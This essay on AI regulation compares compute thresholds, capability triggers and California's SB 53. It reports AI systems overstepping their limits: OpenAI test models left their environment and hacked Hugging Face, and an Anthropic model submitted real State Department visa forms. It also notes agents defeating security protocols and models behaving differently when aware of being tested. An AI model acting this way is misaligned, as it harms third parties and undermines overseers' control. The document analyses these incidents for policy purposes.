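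Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 2 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them give an 87 percent chance of at least one success. The user still has to recognize the right answer, which is easy if running the program shows whether it works, and much harder for advice about a chemical process. A model that misunderstands the problem may also fail in the same way every time, so real gains are often smaller.

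The extra attempts use very little computation compared with training. The hypothetical model with 150 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, 100 attempts take 3 × 10^17 operations, about a thirty-millionth of the 9 × 10^24 used in training. Adding them to the training total wouldn't move the model over any legal threshold, even though the 100 attempts raise its chance of solving the problem from 2 percent to 87 percent.

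*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model can use repeated attempts or longer reasoning. The hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured. But the EU's threshold, the revoked executive order and Britain's non-binding code all leave out inference compute, so none of them would account for this substitution, whatever the true ratio.

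It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress came from this source. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared. But developers increased both inference-time compute and reinforcement learning over the same few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is consistent with the idea that the extra ability depends on having more attempts or tools.

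Computation and tools added after training weaken one of the best arguments for compute thresholds, which is that a developer knows the number before training starts. The developer can still calculate training compute in advance, but can't tell from it how much computation users will later spend on answers or what tools they will attach to the model. People the regulator has never heard of may make those choices months after release.

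### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also train a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), which is called distillation. Because the teacher's outputs already show how to solve the problems, the student can gain much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute.

Suppose a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. It writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, which takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A student model with 20 billion parameters then trains on them, using another 1.2 × 10^23. Even if the law counts the compute used to write the solutions, the total is 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 7 percent of the European threshold. To include the student, a law would also have to count some of the teacher's training compute, which the student's developer may not know.

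New York's RAISE Act originally explicitly covered distilled models. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the March 2026 amendments removed that provision when the state adopted California's wording. The change made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but the act no longer directly addresses this form of drift.

Developers have other ways to make a smaller model from a larger one. They can store its weights as less precise numbers, or delete the weights that matter least. A regulator could reasonably trace these smaller models back to the original and count the original's compute. Distillation is harder to trace because the student model has its own weights, and the teacher may belong to a competitor that sells access to it.

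Distillation gives regulators some warning, because a student model needs a teacher model that already exists. A regulator that has tested the strongest models above the threshold therefore knows something about what smaller models may soon be able to do. To use that knowledge, it needs staff who follow the research closely, because the compute figures that developers report won't show those capabilities.

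### Who can see the drift?

A compute threshold that screens thousands of models soon saves more effort than it took to write. At the invented costs used earlier, it breaks even after about 31 decisions, which an agency screening 3,000 models a year would reach in four days. Drift doesn't undo that saving, but it does make the threshold start to miss dangerous models. The agency won't notice them by checking compute figures, because each one is below the threshold.

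Developers' employees are best placed to notice when a compute threshold is out of date. Outsiders learned in late 2026 how little compute most Claude models had used, and how OpenAI's loss had changed, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish those details. Without such disclosures, an agency would have to rely on estimates like Nesov's, which were about four times too high for the compute of some Claude models.

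California's law requires an annual reassessment of its definition. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by about 65 percent between reassessments. If it halves every four months, it falls by almost 88 percent.

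## Why did California's threshold law not cover the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of the test, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

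California's SB 53 was already in force, but it didn't require OpenAI to tell the state anything. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later.

SB 53 requires a developer to report an event only if it involves one of the developer's frontier models, which the law defines by training compute, and qualifies as a "critical safety incident". OpenAI's proposals for changing the law suggest that it may also not have applied because the models were still in testing.

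### The compute line

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI is almost certainly a "frontier developer", because a company needs only one model above that threshold, or one training run that it intends to take past it, to qualify. But the duty to report covers only incidents involving frontier models. If the two models were below 10^26 operations, the law merely encouraged OpenAI to report the break-in, however serious it was.

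As the mistaken guesses about Claude models showed, outsiders can't easily tell which side of the line OpenAI's two models were on.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require serious harm. One is theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury. Another is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage.

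The break-in doesn't appear to have injured anyone or done more than $1 billion in damage. The drafters foresaw this sort of event, since their definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. They also included intangible property, so stolen data could count, but only if it were worth more than that amount.

A coroner and an accountant could establish most of the facts needed to apply these three clauses, so a regulator needs much less technical expertise. But the clauses leave out every near miss, and safety agencies often learn from near misses what might go wrong next.

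The remaining clause is much more open-ended and can apply even if nobody is hurt. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the model does this outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Whether the Hugging Face break-in fits this clause is arguable. The models got past OpenAI's controls, but finding a gap in them isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI was running a hacking test, which isn't obviously an evaluation designed to make a model deceive its developer, although a company lawyer could argue that it was close enough. Someone would also have to judge whether the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe. An engineer with the test logs could probably answer these questions, but the developer has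 the logs and decides first whether the event qualifies. If the developer decides that it doesn't, the state may not see the evidence.

### Models still in testing

After the incident, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin. Some of the law's duties do apply only after a company releases a model, though the request suggests that all of them do. For example, a developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and giving the model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deployment.

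The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on whether the model has been released, though. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The law has a narrower gap for models partway through training. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. For the first third of the run, the model arguably isn't a frontier model yet, because the definition refers to compute already used. If the model broke into another company's systems then, the developer could argue that the reporting duty didn't apply. OpenAI's amendment would help in that case, but being in testing did not by itself exempt OpenAI's two models.

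### Which condition excluded the event?

The public explanations differ. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. "Threshold" most naturally refers to the definition of an incident here, but it could also mean the compute line. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later said that the state, in its review, had blamed reliance on the compute line.

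California's Government Operations Agency published its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. The recommendations that the Governor listed when announcing it don't show whether the law missed the incident because of its compute threshold or its definition of an incident. One would apply baseline requirements to all AI companies, which would address a badly placed threshold, and another would expand incident reporting, which would address a narrow definition.

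Each company's account also suits its own proposal. Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold. OpenAI's request concerned models in training and the kinds of incident that developers should watch for. As Constantin describes it, the request did not include changing the threshold.

The official reason is therefore unsettled, but the text of SB 53 narrows the possibilities. If the models were below 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold excluded the event regardless of how the law defines an incident. If they were above it, the definition of a critical safety incident excluded the event, unless the deception clause applied, in which case OpenAI should have filed a report. Even with a lower compute threshold, the definition would probably have excluded the break-in.

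### Would the vetoed bill have done better?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed. Pho reports that after the Hugging Face incident, Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

If SB 53 didn't cover the incident because of its compute threshold, SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it either. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also required that training had cost more than $100 million. A state agency could have updated the definition of a covered model, but only from 2027. The same date appears in the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

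If the two models were above the threshold, Wiener has a much better case. SB 1047 would have required a developer to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about a safety incident, which included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties and at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack. Nobody had to be hurt for an incident to count, and the model didn't have to deceive its developer. Leaving a test and breaking into another company's systems fits that wording fairly well, although someone would still have had to judge whether it increased the risk of something much worse.

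Wiener's bill also covered testing more clearly. Its duties began before a developer started to train a covered model, and they included a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down, as LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, summarizes them. Annual outside audits would have started in January 2026. (The audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have come too late to help in July.)

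It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The ability to shut down a model helps little if the developer doesn't know its model is attacking someone, and Hugging Face ended this attack before OpenAI had linked it to its model. A good auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak, but a less skilled one might only have confirmed that the company had a written protocol.

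### What the state now proposes

Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which mentions AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill, including the idea of a "kill switch". The Government Operations Agency had about two months to produce its recommendations and consulted four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services.

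The agency proposes that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety requirements. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input.

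These proposals would replace many bright-line rules with judgment. SB 53 leaves most of the technical work to developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The advocacy group ARI had already objected, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Hugging Face incident supports ARI's objection, since the public learned about it from OpenAI. Mandatory outside testing would give someone other than the developer a chance to find such problems.

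But California doesn't yet have the testers. SB 813, signed in September, creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organizations, but the criteria for approving them aren't due until May 2027, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026). AB 1405, also signed in September, requires AI auditors to register starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organization or an auditor. If the legislature made verification mandatory now, the state would first have to decide who was qualified to do it, and many of the people who know how to test frontier models probably work for the companies that build them.

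Emergency shutdowns would need a different kind of judgment from incident reports, because an unnecessary shutdown could interrupt service for millions of users, while an unnecessary report takes a developer a few hours. Officials would have to decide quickly and with incomplete information, so the state would need experts on call even if it rarely used the power.

It's too early to say how much of the new system would still consist of rules. The "baseline standards" could be precise requirements or general ones. The limit on self-improving AI is also ambiguous. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI described it as a ban. The Governor's office describes it as a power to impose a cap. A ban could work as a bright line, but a power to impose a cap leaves officials to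 decide when to use that power and where to set the cap.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they include an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. A bill passed without one in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would by then be about a third of what it was in December 2026.

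### Changing the line or changing the definition

Suppose the two OpenAI models had each been trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Broadening the definition of an incident would have made no difference, because the models would have been below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered the models, but OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception clause applied. If each model had been trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, lowering the threshold would have made no difference, and a broader definition would have been enough. A legislator who doesn't know the models' training compute would have to lower the threshold and broaden the definition to be sure of covering a similar event.

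A new compute threshold has to be based on evidence about how much compute dangerous models use, and most of that evidence has to come from developers. Writing a new definition takes people who have investigated incidents and can recognize one that looks different from the last.

OpenAI's suggested wording would cover conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face break-in very closely. But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department said its systems were never compromised,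 so OpenAI's wording would probably not cover the episode, and SB 53 does not cover it either.

The White House took the opposite approach in October, when its AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put a defense official in charge of designing the disclosure process. A requirement this broad could cover both episodes, but until someone defines "incident", each company must decide which of its models' mistakes to report.

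California could use a fairly broad definition because the duty is only to report. The Governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A few specialists could review that many. The reports would be more useful if they led to an investigation. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

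The incident shows that an event can fall outside SB 53 even when the model is well above 10^26 FLOP, so checking the compute line isn't enough. California's annual reassessment might not address this. The law tells the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it doesn't list the definition of a critical safety incident. One incident can't show how often a compute line fails, or whether an open standard would have worked better.

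## Do fixed capability triggers track risk better, and how much expertise do they need?

A compute threshold misses dangerous models when developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. A capability trigger avoids this problem because it is tied to a specific dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a test or an expert judgment shows that a model has reached that point, the developer takes on a duty, such as adding safeguards before release. The duty applies however much compute the developer used, and even if it distilled the model from a larger one.

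Most capability triggers are in policies that AI companies write for themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, then use test results when making decisions about development and release. Anthropic's triggers also have a legal role, because it applies them through the framework it uses to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

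Anthropic has two capability triggers for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

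The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It has "Critical" capability if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

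### A rule that people apply as a standard

These triggers are written like rules, but applying them takes expert judgment, as it would under a standard. The company writes them before it builds the model, each is either met or not, and meeting one brings a known set of precautions. Police can enforce a speed limit with a radar gun, but no instrument measures "significantly help", so experts have to decide what it means for each new model. In Diver's terms, the wording is congruent, since it describes the danger itself, but it is neither transparent nor accessible.

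Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, says it is hard to tell with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. The company treats its recent models as if they had. It screens conversations with classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), limits who can get an exemption, pays people to find weaknesses and protects their weights from theft. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced biology.

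Assuming that a model has reached the trigger takes less expertise than determining whether it has. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards are already in place. This works well when the safeguards have few downsides, but they also block legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work in virology and toxicology. So someone still had to decide which biology was dangerous, but for users' requests rather than for the whole model.

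A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, points out that companies make many decisions before a model has clearly crossed a line. It proposes keeping the existing triggers and adding warning levels between them, based on the obstacles to making a weapon that a model removes. This would make the companies' responses more predictable but give experts more lines to judge.

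A correct judgment also achieves little if the company doesn't carry out the duty it triggers. Constantin reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A regulator that checked only whether Anthropic had judged its models correctly would have missed this.

### The judgment on Claude Mythos 5.2

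Anthropic released its next version in two forms on November 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence from the system card. Teams had 16 hours to work with the model on a scientific problem involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model,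 and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare-earth scenario. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best one.

Anthropic also described weaknesses in the model without scoring them. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging which technical details mattered. The company had to weigh those weaknesses against the time saved, and its policy sets no number of days saved that would count as replacing a scarce expert.

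Mowshowitz agreed that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2, but doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, and wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. That last point is a serious objection to treating the trigger as a rule, because an outsider can't check whether the company applied the line correctly unless the company says in advance which result would cross it.

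Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two automated tests related to CB-2, but the scores settled little. In one test, the model had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and design better ones. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants on both parts. In the other, it had to predict which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and it did better than a specialized protein model used in a simple way. It therefore passed at least the lower mark on both tests, but Anthropic considers such tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a decision.

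Anthropic also paired each of five PhD biologists with someone skilled at using AI and had the teams plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

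That comes close to the wording of CB-2. A plant-disease specialist isn't necessarily one of the world's few leading experts, though, and five teams are a very small sample. Anthropic gave more weight to failings its reviewers saw elsewhere. The model rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak questions, sometimes misreported papers' findings and proposed laboratory plans that ignored the available space and staff. These are sensible reasons, but another panel could have weighed the same evidence differently.

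The experts sometimes disagreed widely. Two chemistry reviewers thought the help they got from Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic also tested an earlier version with its safeguards removed. It suspected that this version had worse judgment than the final model, which made the company slightly less confident in its conclusion.

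*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with the decision but objected that it may have depended on fewer than ten experts. No third party had checked the biological and chemical risk claims. The review also said that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic gave the model a million tokens, which cost about $50, while the human participants could spend two or three hours on the task, at an estimated pay rate of $150 to $250 an hour, according to the review.

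Even this limited checking takes a lot of skilled time. If 32 different people took part in the two scenarios for Mythos 5.2 and each worked the full 16 hours, they spent about 64 working days in total. That is close to the hypothetical 60 expert-days used earlier for a single assessment, but it covers only one exercise on one kind of danger and excludes the time of the people who designed it and graded the reports. Anthropic made at least four decisions about CB-2 between June and November 2026.

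The company can also change the trigger. Anthropic revised the wording of its trigger for new weapons on May 26, 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Mythos 5, which came out shortly afterward, Anthropic called its decision that the model had not reached CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The new wording may well be better, and the people who run the tests are well placed to notice when a definition is wrong, but they work for the company that wants to release the model.

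### A trigger with a number in it

Anthropic's trigger for AI that speeds up AI research is more precise. It applies if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also applies if AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which the company calls dramatic acceleration.

A few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The main estimate was just below the trigger, but the upper end was well above it. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached the trigger. Mowshowitz, who reports the estimate, thought the company was wrong. Although the trigger is clear, no one can tell from such an uncertain estimate whether the model reached it.

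The words around the number also require judgment, such as whether four months of faster progress is "sustained", and how much of the speedup the company should attribute to AI if it also hired more people and bought more chips. A number reduces the need for expertise only when someone can measure the quantity fairly easily and accurately, as an engineer usually can with training compute.

### Do the tests track real danger?

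A test of biological knowledge is itself a proxy for risk. As SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains, an AI model can find a weakness in software and write the code to exploit it entirely on a computer, but someone who wants to do harm with biology also has to get materials and equipment and make the experiments work. SecureBio, which designs biosecurity tests, thinks policymakers may be surprised both by what should count as dangerous and by when it appears.

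On SecureBio's virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while the average expert scored 0.221. The test consists of multiple-choice questions, some with images, and doesn't measure the laboratory skills that virologists also have, so the scores don't show that the model is more than twice as useful as a virologist.

Anthropic is dropping another of SecureBio's tests, in which the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The company found that automatic grading could be over-inclusive, accepting designs that wouldn't work biologically, and under-inclusive, rejecting valid ones.

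Researchers can check for real danger more directly by giving some novices access to a model and comparing them with novices who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) did this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and about 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

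This is good evidence that models that scored well on written tests didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Only four people in one group and five in the other finished the core tasks, so a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People who already have some laboratory skill might also gain more than beginners, because they can tell when the model is wrong.

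The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and the results came out the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Such a trial needs a safe laboratory, biologists to choose harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, staff to supervise beginners, and statisticians. If each participant spent only five days in the laboratory (a hypothetical figure), the trial would take 765 days of participants' time, plus the experts' time. A company that releases a model every few weeks can't run such a trial for each one, and Anthropic sometimes omits them for models that don't advance the frontier.

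Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, so an evaluator needs to understand the model as well as the biology. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of Anthropic's automated behavior audits of Mythos 5.2, graders found signs that the model's awareness of being tested had influenced what it did, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. These audits weren't biology tests, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic didn't report how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

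### How quickly does a test score expire?

A legislator could try to remove the judgment by setting a score on a published test as the trigger, but a test can become too easy for AI models within months. When ARC Prize released the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, while the best AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

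That result used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 percent. If a law had set the trigger at 80 percent, the model would have exceeded it only on the adapted setup. So a law based on a score would also have to specify the tools, time and number of attempts a model gets, and someone would have to revise those details as people found better ways to use the models.

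Older tests stayed useful for longer. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

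A trigger that every new model reaches can still be right. If a score of 80 percent meant that a model could help build a weapon, the law should cover every model that got it. But if the score was only an early sign of danger, it stops separating dangerous models from harmless ones once they all pass. Anthropic found this with its automated tests of AI research skill. Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them, so it stopped running them for Mythos 5.1 and relied more on its own researchers' judgment, based on their experience with the model.

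*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Replacing a measure takes more expertise than raising a threshold. For example, Anthropic's RNA and virus-shell tests used unpublished data from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. An agency would need a steady supply of such data and people who could turn it into a fair test. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic had apparently not added an automated CB-2 test since May 28.

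### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. As Kaplan summarizes the proposal, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone.

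Perplexity has some of the advantages of a bright line. A developer can measure it before the later stages of training by running the model on a sample of text, without a panel of biologists. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute threshold misses. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thought it was much better than compute alone, but not necessarily the right measure for setting limits. The companies can't yet compare their figures directly, because each tests its models on its own code. Only the trends are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply.

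Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with the company's loss curve and three objections. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines the results of many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, with a lower loss (about 0.876 versus about 0.902), but it scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

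Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to game, because a developer can change the figure by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. An agency could reduce this problem by using its own secret text sample and a fixed procedure, but it would need an engineer who could tell when a company had trained a model to do unusually badly on that sample.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. An AI company at the perplexity limit could stop improving pre-training and put its compute into reinforcement learning, making the model more capable without changing its measured perplexity. A minimum leverage ratio pushes banks toward riskier assets in much the same way.

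These are strong objections to using perplexity alone, but Kaplan would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements are closer to the dangers that worry both companies, but they bring back the difficulties of capability triggers, including the dispute over whether 1.9 is really less than 2.

### Compute thresholds and capability triggers compared

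| | Compute threshold | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per model | One multiplication for most models, a few days of an engineer's time near the line | Weeks or months of specialists' time for each danger |
| Timing | Before training starts | After the developer has a model to test |
| Fit with the danger | Crude | Close in wording, but the tests are proxies too |
| Drift | The number goes out of date as training methods improve | The wording can last for years, but tests may expire within months |
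| Evidence | Training records, which a cloud company can partly confirm | The model, the test results and the experts' ratings, mostly in the developer's hands |

A capability trigger identifies dangerous models better, provided that good experts apply it. It can cover a small biology model or a distilled one and exempt a large model that turns out to be harmless. That advantage disappears if nobody tests the small model. An agency can't put thousands of models a year through exercises like Anthropic's, and a developer that has never employed a biologist may not suspect that its model needs testing.

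The workload is manageable for the few models at the frontier. An agency that tested ten models a year for three dangers each, at 64 expert-days per test, would need about nine full-time specialists. But a virologist can't replace a cybersecurity expert, and the agency would have to compete with AI companies to hire both. It would need fewer staff if it only reviewed the companies' tests, though reviewers would still need to know enough to notice, for example, that an RNA test gave the model too few tokens.

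Compute triggers have an advantage in timing over capability triggers, especially because, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, tests may fail to detect a new ability before release. If a trigger applies only at release, a company's staff may also have used a dangerous model for weeks by then. Anthropic's employees, for instance, used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their research before its release. A developer can test unfinished versions, as Anthropic does, but the results may not hold for the final one.

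A capability trigger can also drift, although more slowly than a compute threshold. OpenAI's trigger uses the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline. Anthropic's CB-2 trigger refers instead to the expertise that is "currently" the main barrier, so its meaning could change as knowledge spreads or equipment improves. A fixed baseline is easier to apply consistently, but it becomes less relevant as ordinary tools improve.

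Capability judgments are also harder for outsiders to check, even when the company gives them access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the company had removed material. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust a judgment they cannot repeat.

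Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would address part of the outside review's complaint about Mythos 5.1 if the evaluators include people who can judge biological risk.

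## What does an open standard demand of an AI regulator?

A capability trigger at least specifies which danger a developer must test for. Under an open duty of "reasonable" care or "adequate" safeguards, someone also has to decide which dangers matter, how to test for them and how much protection is enough. The developer decides first, and an agency, an outside verifier or a court may then disagree.

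### The company

California's SB 53 relies most heavily on the company. It was the first state law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. A developer over both the compute and revenue thresholds must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. But the law doesn't define what counts as doing these things well. A company can choose its own capability thresholds, as long as it describes them and does what it said it would do.

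Letting each developer write its own framework takes very little expertise from the state at first, and the people who write the framework know the models best. It also produces rules of a sort, because the developer is bound by its promises. Suppose one developer promises that five outside biologists will each test every new model for 40 hours, while another promises "appropriate expert review". An official could show that the first developer had broken its promise by checking a list of names and some time sheets. The state would need a biologist, and probably a lawsuit, to show that the second had broken its promise. A cautious company lawyer will therefore prefer the vague promise.

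The maximum penalty for breaking a promise is also small. Legislators cut it from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to write a framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 is based on "trust but verify", an idea from the California Report by Bommasani and colleagues. The law makes companies disclose evidence about their models' risks, which should help lawmakers write better laws later. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 with writers from GovAI and other research groups, explains why the state might start with disclosure. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

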